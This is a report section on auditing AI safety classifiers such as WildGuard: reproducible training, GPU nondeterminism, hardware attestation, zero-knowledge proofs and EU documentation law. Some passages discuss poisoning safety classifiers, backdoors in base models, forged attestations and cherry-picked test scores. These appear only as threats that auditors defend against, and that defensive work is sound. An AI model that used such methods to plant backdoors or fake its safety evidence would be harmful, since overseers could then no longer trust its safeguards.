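In a text file of a few kilobytes, Ai2 could have supplied nearly everything that is missing. An exact dataset version would also have cleared up a discrepancy in the paper. Han and colleagues say that they started their test set with 1,725 pairs of prompts and answers and then removed some labels, but in their overview of benchmarks they list between 1,756 and 1,777 items for each task. Ai2 says the published dataset has about 88,500 rows, which fits the lower figure of 1,725. Someone who rebuilds the model and gets a slightly different score cannot be sure that they used the same test.

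A rebuilt model with the same weights as the original could still fail a hash comparison, because saving weights in a different file format changes the hash. Ai2's repository holds the weights in two formats, one of which Ai2 added long after the release. An auditor should therefore compare the weight values.

### Why the same inputs can give different weights

If Ai2 had published every item in the table, the auditor's weights could still differ from Ai2's because computers round. They store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. In double precision, a common 64-bit format:

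(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In the first line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. The second line would need the intermediate result −9,999,999,999,999,999, but at this size double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds it to −10¹⁶ and loses the 1.

Training involves a vast number of long sums, and a GPU splits each one among many small processing units that work in parallel. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that GPU types differ in the number and size of these units, so they group the numbers differently. Software adds more variation because libraries may choose among several routines for the same operation, depending on the hardware or even on a timing measurement, and these routines add in different orders, according to *CertiSum*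 (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Fixing the order of every addition is not enough to rebuild the model exactly if the auditor uses another manufacturer's chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that programmers can see only part of how NVIDIA's specialized matrix units round. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) adds that some machines compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, and that Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

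These differences start in the last digits but grow during training. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same seed, software version and deterministic library settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training continued.

An auditor with the same GPUs as the maker therefore has a better chance of reproducing the model, provided both used deterministic settings. These take some effort. For one training setup, vLLM's *Reproducibility* page tells users to uninstall one library, switch on deterministic modes in two programs, and set at least three more variables. Han and colleagues mention no such settings, so WildGuard's training may not have been repeatable even on Ai2's own machines.

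### Methods for repeatable training

Researchers have found several ways to make training match across different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues have the maker compute with extra digits and round after each step, which removes most of the small differences. Rounding fails when a result lies almost midway between two rounded values. If the maker's GPU computes 0.4999999 and the auditor's computes 0.5000001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The maker therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. In their experiments, the auditor needed to correct at most about 25 values per update.

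Both sides also store hashes of the weights during training, so they can locate a disagreement by repeatedly halving the range to search. With a hash after each of WildGuard's 1,356 updates, 11 comparisons would find the first update on which the two sides differ. A dishonest maker could tamper with the rounding log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let it choose only among nearly identical models, not add a backdoor of its choice. They left multi-GPU training, which Ai2 used for WildGuard, to future work.

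Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn instead force every machine to add in the same order and round in the same way. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, OPEN-1B, and published its data, its code and a hash for each of its 80,957 updates. Anyone can replay a single update on one ordinary computer and compare hashes. But at the speed Gensyn reports, one high-end GPU would need about 2.4 years to replay them all, so Gensyn wants many auditors to share the work.

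Auditors would have to check every update to rule out tampering. An auditor who checked 1,000 updates at random would have only a 1.2 percent chance of catching a single altered one. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Gensyn also describes its arithmetic library as proprietary, so auditors partly depend on the developer's software.

Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Their method works for a format that stores numbers in about four bits each. Products of such short numbers have few digits, so a GPU's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can often add them without rounding. The software uses little computation to check whether this holds, and recomputes the remaining sums exactly. For one model, 99.2 percent of matrix multiplication results needed no more digits than ordinary arithmetic provides.

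| Method | Hardware with identical results | Largest test of identical results | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | Fine-tuning a model with 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal for the maker, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | Training a model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch | 5.2 to 6.8 times normal |
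| Rhyner and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 200 updates of a model with 8 billion parameters | 12 to 61 percent longer with larger inputs, up to 77 percent with smaller ones |

The last column compares each method with a different baseline, so the figures give only a rough ranking. Repeatability on an unchanged set of machines adds much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported overhead of 2 percent for Megatron Core, a widely used training library.

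Another approach is to accept rebuilt weights that differ slightly from the originals. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that defeated such schemes by using the permitted margin to forge the evidence.

Even the slowest of these methods would be practical for a safeguard the size of WildGuard, since taking 6.8 times as long would extend training from five hours to 34. The maker has to use the method in the original run, so an auditor cannot make WildGuard's 2024 weights reproducible afterward. Ai2 could, however, train a new version with repeatable arithmetic and publish the complete record.

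Makers also have their own reasons to do this. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at TikTok's owner ByteDance, compare training runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults that would otherwise stay hidden for weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model fully deterministic, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

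### Identical weights, identical decisions or similar scores

An auditor who cannot reproduce the exact weights can still compare the rebuilt model's behavior with the original's. The auditor can use any of three standards for this comparison, and they support very different conclusions.

| Standard | What a match shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | The published inputs produced this model, with no hidden data or later changes | Whether the data and labels are good; anything hidden in the base model |
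| Identical decisions on a test set | The two models behave alike on prompts of this kind | Behavior on other prompts, including a secret phrase |
| Statistically similar performance | The published scores are plausible for this recipe | Which prompts the model gets wrong; whether the maker used other data or another base model |

The standards can even rank two rebuilds differently. Suppose an auditor tests a published classifier and two rebuilds on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

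| | Published model | Rebuild A | Rebuild B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 450 | 449 | 450 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| F1 score | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Decisions that differ from the published model's | – | 2 | 120 |

Rebuild A is much closer to the original than rebuild B, although B's F1 score is the better match. Rebuild B misses 30 harmful prompts that the published model catches and catches 30 that the published model misses, and it differs in the same way on 60 harmless prompts. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time could disagree on as many as 200 of the 1,000 prompts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which two models that differ only in their seed are both 60 percent accurate but agree on 20 percent of their predictions.

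To judge whether 120 differences are suspicious, the auditor could train five models with different seeds and compare them with one another. If two rebuilds typically differ on about 120 prompts, the published model's differences could come from the seed alone. If they typically differ on only 20 but each differs from the published model on about 120, the maker probably used undisclosed data or settings. For WildGuard, five rebuilds would take about 100 GPU-hours.

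*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study of chat models, reports results from five models trained for each combination of base model and dataset, with only the seed changed. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

WildGuard's own results show that similar performance is weak evidence that two models share a base model. Han and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five other base models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. All six models had F1 scores between 88.2 and 89.5 on the prompts in WildGuard's test set. The set is small enough that chance alone can shift a score by about 1.5 points either way, so comparing scores would not reveal that a maker had used a different base model from the one it named.

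Small changes to the training data can be hard to notice. When Han and colleagues left out the prompts from real conversations, which make up 2 percent of the training data, the F1 score fell from 88.9 to 88.7 on their own test prompts but from 70.8 to 60.5 on ToxicChat's real user questions. An auditor who can compare only scores should therefore use several test sets from different sources.

Identical decisions are stronger evidence. If two models agree on 1,725 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.17 percent of similar prompts. In a service that handles a million such prompts a day, the models could still disagree on up to about 1,700 of them.

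### Getting the same answer twice

Before comparing decisions, the auditor should check that each model gives the same output when it is rerun on the same input. A server often processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size can change how the GPU groups its sums. Outputs vary mainly because the server's load, and therefore the batch size, varies, according to a passage of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted by Willison (2025). The post shows that the usual explanation, parallel processing combined with rounding, is incomplete, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

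In one lab's experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off. After the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives these figures. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

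Models that reason at length before they answer are more exposed to this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a tiny rounding difference in the first few words can lead to a different chain of reasoning. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the batch size and the number and type of GPUs changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. WildGuard writes only three short labels, so it probably varies much less than a safeguard that reasons first, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. An auditor can largely avoid the problem by running both models on the same machine with a fixed batch size.

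### Base models and private data

WildGuard's fine-tuning took about 20 GPU-hours, which a university or a small company can afford. Training a base model takes far more compute. Gensyn used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, to train a model less than a quarter the size of WildGuard's base. The recipe on NVIDIA's *Stage 0* page for a 550-billion-parameter model uses 768 GPUs by default.

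An auditor therefore has to accept the base model as it is and identify it by its hash. If the base model contains a backdoor, her rebuild starts with the same backdoor, and matching weights will not reveal it. An auditor of WildGuard could not retrain the base model even with enough money, because Mistral AI released the model's weights but not its training data. Specialized hardware, the subject of the next section, might one day provide evidence about such training runs without anyone having to repeat them.

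A maker can also choose a base model with public training data. Han and colleagues tried Ai2's own OLMo as one alternative. Its average F1 score on public tests was almost the same as Mistral's for prompts (85.9 against 86.1) and 2.7 points lower for answers. That loss seems acceptable for a safeguard if outsiders can inspect all of its training data.

A rebuild requires the training data, which some makers cannot publish, as with Falconsai's explicit images. But a company could let one auditor repeat the fine-tuning under a confidentiality agreement, on the company's own computers if necessary. If the resulting weights matched the original model's, the auditor could sign a statement linking the hash of the private dataset to the hash of the model.

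### Faults that a rebuild repeats

A faithful rebuild also reproduces every mistake in the training data. GPT-4 labeled many of WildGuard's examples, and Han and colleagues had people check a sample of 500. They agreed with GPT-4 on 92 percent of the labels for prompt harm, 95 percent for refusal, and only 82 percent for response harm. If the 82 percent rate holds for all 35,642 pairs from this part of the dataset, people would dispute about 6,400 of the response-harm labels. Many of these are probably borderline cases, since the human annotators of the test set often disagreed with one another too.

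OpenAI's moderation service labeled the prompts from real conversations. On WildGuard's own test prompts, that service had an F1 score of 12.1, which implies that it caught fewer than one harmful prompt in ten. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, so it may have done better on ordinary conversations. Still, some of the 944 real prompts it labeled harmless may be harmful, and every exact rebuild of WildGuard would be trained on the same labels.

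Faults in the data can also be deliberate. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt safety classifiers through their training data. If this happened before the maker published its dataset, an honest rebuild would contain the same corruption, and its weights would match the original's perfectly. The auditor would at least know that the cause lay in the published data or the base model. With WildGuard, she could then search all 86,759 training items for the corruption.

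## Hardware-backed evidence of training and test results

Outsiders need a safeguard's training data to retrain it and its weights to repeat a test, but some makers can release neither. Falcons AI may have good reasons to keep 80,000 training images private, and a company that rents out its classifier will not give competitors the weights. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the maker's computers, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor instead of the maker.

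The maker can also run the training or the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor often called an enclave. The processor then signs a statement of which program ran, on which inputs, and with what result. Outsiders can check the statement without seeing the data or the weights.

### Remote attestation, step by step

This procedure is known as remote attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe versions for testing a secret model on secret prompts. Combined and simplified, the steps are:

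1. The maker and the auditor agree on a test program. Each builds it from public source code and notes the hash that the finished program should have.
2. The host starts an enclave. Each layer of software, from the firmware to the test program, is hashed as it loads. Together these hashes form the "measurement".
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. Its signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a genuine chip signed.
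4. The maker and the auditor compare the measurement with the hash they expected. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The maker encrypts the model for the enclave's key and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test prompts. The enclave decrypts both and hashes them.
6. The enclave runs the test. The processor signs a final statement that binds the measurement, the hashes of the model and the prompts, and the score.
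7. The enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log.

The first step requires reproducible builds. Without them, as Trask and colleagues point out, a user can see that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. Users have to trust the chip maker for the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because those layers are closed.

### What an attested F1 score proves

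Suppose the maker of a prompt classifier claims that the model with hash H scored F1 = 0.85 on dataset D under policy P at threshold t. F1, the combination of precision and recall used in most safeguard tests, can also be written in counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Here "caught" and "missed" refer to harmful prompts, and "false alarms" are harmless prompts that the classifier flags. The table shows what a valid attestation would establish about each part of the claim.

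| Part of the claim | What the attestation proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash H | The program tested exactly these weights | Whether the maker's service runs the same weights |
| Dataset D | The program used exactly these prompts and labels | Whether the labels are right and the prompts resemble real ones |
| Policy P | The model received exactly this text | Whether the policy suits the customer |
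| Threshold t | The program applied this cutoff | Whether the maker tried other cutoffs first |
| F1 = 0.85 | The program calculated this score from these inputs | How the errors divide between misses and false alarms |

In *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the signed accuracy statement contains the score and the hashes of the model and test set. A safeguard's statement would also have to include the policy and the threshold, unless they were part of the measured program. If neither the statement nor the program covered the policy, the maker could loosen it, rerun the test and obtain an equally valid signature.

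The F1 score has the same weakness as Falconsai's accuracy figure. If D contains 200 harmful prompts, a classifier that catches 153 of them with 7 false alarms has an F1 of 0.85, and so does one that catches 190 with 57 false alarms. The program should therefore output all the counts. The same statement could include the other items in the minimum test record described earlier.

### Records made during training

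Attestation can also cover training. The signed statement would contain the hashes of both the dataset and the resulting weights, so it would link the two, which a hash of Falcons AI's images alone cannot do. An auditor would get much of the evidence that exact retraining provides without anyone having to repeat the run. Like repeatable arithmetic, attestation works only if the maker uses it in the original run.

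The simplest prototype, described in *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), is a training platform that does not use trusted hardware. Users submit a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run their own code on the platform. For every job, the platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and writes and signs an AIBOM. Because the platform's operator vouches for the record, an auditor has to trust that operator and its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

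The record is credible because users' code is restricted, but that restriction also rules out most safeguards. The prototype handles only sorting and prediction tasks on images and tables, in TensorFlow. It could perhaps train a small image filter, but not a language model such as Llama Guard. It also accepts poisoned data that is in the right format.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted hardware to track a model from data preparation to deployment. At each stage, the system signs a record of the inputs and outputs. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a deployed classifier back to its dataset, and a missing or altered stage breaks the chain. All three researchers work at Intel, and the prototype requires users to trust Intel hardware.

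Laminator produces what Duddu and colleagues call verifiable property cards, which are model cards whose entries carry attestations. A short script inside the enclave measures one property, such as accuracy or the share of women in a dataset, and the processor signs the result. Each new property needs a new script. The prototype ran on ordinary processors without GPUs, so training was slow, and a film review classifier with fewer than two million parameters took about 59 hours to train.

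*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the idea to language models and adds a GPU that can attest to its own state. Training programs often leave large datasets on disk and read them in random order, so an attacker could swap a record after the system had hashed the dataset. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position, when the record is used. It then multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result regardless of the order in which the records were read.

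### Tests on secret prompts

Attestable Audits applies the method to safety benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On ToxicChat, one of these benchmarks, the model gave toxic answers to 2.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 2.6 percent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, a difference of one answer.

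The enclave had no GPU, so the researchers had to compress the model to four bits per weight. The compressed model got 51.4 percent right on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the original, and compression explains part of the gap. The protocol can attest that one file is a compressed version of another, but their scores are not interchangeable, so a customer who runs the full model needs a test of that model.

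| System | Trusted hardware | Largest model tested | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | None | Small TensorFlow models | About 0.4 seconds per training job |
| Laminator | Intel SGX, no GPU | 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.35 percent for training and accuracy tests |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | Search-ranking models built on 2-billion-parameter models | Under 8 percent for training, in preliminary tests |
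| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU | 8 billion parameters | 0.1 to 2.3 percent for fine-tuning, up to 11 percent for tests |
| Attestable Audits | AWS Nitro, no GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 2.2 times the cost of the same processor without an enclave |

The percentages for Laminator and PAL\*M leave out the slowdown from the enclave itself, because both teams' baseline runs were already inside one. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds under 7 percent overhead for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion one. Adding the eight-billion figure to PAL\*M's worst case gives a total overhead of less than 20 percent for testing a safeguard of that size.

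Attestable Audits reports that its enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its price table shows that this is the ratio for an ordinary processor. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, which newer hardware makes unnecessary.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test that used such hardware. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an H100 GPU, on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not receive the model's weights. A 2024 trial had used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of data.

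Secret code was a harder problem than secret data. A model's own software could copy the prompts out of the enclave, so the evaluators would normally want to read the code, but it may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets the maker redact parts of the code if the enclave can confirm that those parts call only harmless, publicly known functions. Gemini depended on too much proprietary code for this to work fully. AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the evaluation with MLCommons, knowingly accepted this limitation.

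AVERI's staff also judged the model's answers, and an attestation cannot cover human judgment. Safeguard classifiers are easier to test in this respect because they output labels, so a program in the enclave can compare these with the correct labels and calculate the whole score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The maker first commits to its weights by publishing a short value computed from them. It then proves that these weights produced a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and a flaw in a processor does not help anyone forge a proof.

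Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with seven billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a much faster result for a model of about that size. zkLLM took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens of text, 341 times as long as running the model without a proof. Results still vary widely between systems, and DeepProve took 1,278 seconds on the same length of text with a model of only 270 million parameters.

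At zkLLM's speed, proving a seven-billion-parameter classifier's results on 1,725 prompts of that length would take about 16 hours, compared with under three minutes to run the test. That is practical once per release, but not for every customer request. Proving the results of a safeguard that reasons at length before answering would take much longer, because it generates many more tokens.

Proofs of training are also getting faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per training step, for a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Checking the final proof took under 0.2 seconds. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times are for a spot check on 512 tokens, while a full training run processes many millions. For now, of the two methods,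 only trusted hardware can be used to fine-tune a model the size of WildGuard with just a few percent of overhead.

### Forged attestations

*Crossroads* (2026), a paper on blockchain software, cites recent attacks on widely deployed trusted hardware products. Some exposed secrets, and others let the attacker forge attestations. Forgery is the greater danger for an auditor, because a maker that extracted the signing key from a single chip could sign any score it liked without running a test.

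Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud operator and the chip maker to collude, but this is true only if the chips are secure. Atlas and PAL\*M do not claim to defend against physical attacks or side channels (information leaks through signs such as timing), which is reasonable for a prototype. But a developer that tests its own model in its own building has a motive to cheat and unlimited access to the machine, so an auditor should insist that tests run in a data center the developer doesn't own.

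The Gemini test did not meet that standard. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also could not independently rebuild some of the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google. That matters less for their main concern, keeping the prompts out of future training data, than it would for convincing a skeptic that a score is real.

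Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several companies' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. But the model and the prompts then pass through every system, and a single broken one could leak them. Users can also reject reports from chips with outdated firmware. That does not settle how to treat a score signed last year by a chip that researchers broke this year. A dated entry in a transparency log would at least show that the signed score existed before the flaw became public.

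### Poor tests and hand-picked results

Hardware can work correctly and still sign a worthless test result. The card masker from the first section would earn a perfect attested score on a test in which no card number contains spaces. Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation ran but not that it was the right one. They propose that trusted organizations issue separate certificates for good datasets. An auditor would then check two signatures, one from the chip for the calculation and one from, say, a standards body for the test set.

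Attestation can help with one weakness of tests, which is that test sets may overlap with the training data. A script in an enclave could compare the two datasets and output only the number of matches, so outsiders would not have to rely on the maker's own search. If the training run was also attested, the hashes would show that the script had searched the data the model was trained on.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. Suppose a maker does this with 27 classifiers that all have a true F1 of 0.82, and each measured score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.015. The best of the 27 will score about 0.85 on average. An attestation of that score would be accurate even if the maker never reported the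 other 26. The maker could get a similar effect from one model by trying many thresholds or wordings of the policy.

One remedy is for the maker to commit to the test in advance by publishing the hashes of the model, the test program and the policy, along with the threshold, in a transparency log. A commitment without a result would then look suspicious. In Attestable Audits, the enclave already publishes an attestation of its new key before it receives the model. If the log included this attestation, outsiders could see which tests had started but never finished. Each entry would also have to name the maker, because each of the 27 variants has a different hash and nothing else would connect them.

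A commitment is of little use if the maker owns the test set, since it can run the test privately and commit only once it knows the result. Having the auditor hold the prompts prevents this, and the designs used in Attestable Audits and the Gemini test both allow it. The auditor can then count the attempts and limit them. She should also replace some of the prompts regularly, because the maker can learn from even a bare score whether its last change helped. The contract should require publication of every result. In the system that Trask and colleagues used, the two parties choose who receives the result, so they could agree not to publish a bad one.

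### Safeguards in use

None of these projects reports a publicly released safeguard model with an attested training record or test score. For the five text safeguards compared earlier, developers publish their results in ordinary tables, which readers must either trust or reproduce.

In the closest example, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a Telegram chatbot whose users can ask for proof that a particular safety check ran before it answered. The enclave runs the program that calls the check, and the signed statement covers that program and the answer. In simulated attacks, verification caught every altered program, answer and attestation. If Anthropic's contractor platforms had rejected answers that lacked such proof, the missing classifiers would have been discovered on the first day instead of after eleven months.

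The protection added 25 to 38 percent to response times. Because the safeguard model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside provider's servers, the attestation showed that the program had called it but not which weights had produced the response. The safeguard was also weak on ToxicChat, where 59 percent of its flags were right and it caught 54 percent of the unsafe content, for an F1 of 0.56. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a safeguard ran as proof of safety, especially since a dishonest developer can keep testing against an open model until something gets through.

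Computing overhead no longer explains why makers do not attest their test scores. PAL\*M fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, about the size of IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, with less than 2 percent extra time. At about 120 billion parameters, gpt-oss-safeguard is much larger than any model in the table, but a maker could start with a smaller model. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and reviewing each other's code.

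## What EU law requires suppliers to document

Makers of safeguards have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. The two EU laws most likely to require more documentation are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Many content filters fall outside the AI Act's own definition of "safety component".

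The definition of a safety component changed on July 27, 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect. A safety component is now a part of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function", or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The amendment added that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, sets that purpose in its manuals, technical documents and advertising.

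Meeting the definition creates few duties by itself. The heavy documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, for which EU product law requires an outside safety assessment, or because it is such a product itself. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants.

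### A toxicity filter and an insulin pump

If a filter that removes insults from a shop chatbot's replies fails, a customer reads something rude. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not count reputational harm, purely financial loss or inconvenience as danger to health, safety or property, so this filter is not a safety component. The bank's card filter probably isn't one either, because it mainly protects customers from financial loss.

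A filter for suicide and self-harm is harder to classify. The draft guidelines count serious harm to mental health as harm to health and list false negatives among the possible failures. A classifier sold to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide would therefore probably meet the definition. But it would not be high-risk by the product route, because an ordinary chatbot does not need an outside safety assessment.

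An AI monitor that stops an insulin pump when a dose looks dangerous is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. According to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act high risk classification guidelines medical device guide*, medical devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need an assessment by a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor), which makes the AI in them high-risk. Insulin pumps belong to these classes. The AI in simple class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, is generally not high-risk.

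The guidelines are not binding and quote the definition from before the amendment. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

One new rule directly concerns content filters. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not market an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council name prompt guardrails and content filters as examples, and expect safeguards to "demonstrably" prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company that relied on Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection* would need better evidence than the 98 percent accuracy reported on the model's card. But the rule specifies no test or document, so the company would have to work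 out for itself what counts as proof.

### Technical documentation for high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling it. Annex IV of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the rest of the amended law, lists the contents. Three items matter most for a safeguard:

- any pretrained models or tools from other companies, and how the provider used or changed them
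- where relevant, the origin of the training data, and how the developers selected and labeled it
- the tests, with the accuracy measures, the main characteristics of the test data, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires much more documentation than most public model cards contain. The documentation covers the whole system, so software that ranks job applicants would need an entry for its toxicity filter even though the filter is not a safety component. Annex IV does not require file hashes, so a regulator could receive a complete test report and still be unable to tell whether the tested file is the one in the product. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

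The provider must also show that the training data meets quality criteria, which is difficult if another company trained the model. Article 25 therefore requires the provider and each supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The amendment extended this requirement to AI models and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. If the insulin pump's maker licensed its monitor from another company, it could use this rule to ask how that company labeled its data.

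The rule exempts suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption spares volunteers from negotiating contracts with every company that uses their work. It also covers companies that could easily answer questions, because it depends on the license and not on the supplier's size.

If a customer turns a complete AI system, such as a hosted moderation service, into a high-risk one, the original provider has a separate duty to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not make that change, and cautious providers will probably do so in every contract.

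*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from the Brussels research center CERRE, describes real supply chains as far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

Most text safeguards start from a general-purpose model, one that can perform many tasks. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

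The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exempt open-source models from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and instructions are public, unless a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model seldom takes on these duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If nobody can estimate that amount, the threshold for ordinary models is a third of 10²³ operations.

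WildGuard's fine-tuning took about 20 hours of GPU time. At the chips' top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, that is

20 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is about 1,500 times larger than the step that turns a language model into a safety classifier. That step therefore does not trigger the rule, although it largely determines which prompts the classifier blocks.

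Some safeguards are harder to classify as general-purpose or not. WildGuard outputs three short labels, so it no longer looks like a general-purpose model. gpt-oss-safeguard might still be one, because OpenAI built it from its own general-purpose model, and it applies whatever policy the customer writes and explains its reasoning. If it does count as general-purpose, the open-source exception in Article 25 does not apply, and OpenAI would need a written agreement with any company that built it into a high-risk product.

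Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, whose transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form. The form shows whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognized) can give a provider the legal presumption that it complies, so signing the code does not. The Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

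### Bills of materials under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. According to the annexes on cyberresilienceact.eu, it must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". A manufacturer could meet this minimum without listing a library nested several layers down, as Log4j was in some programs.

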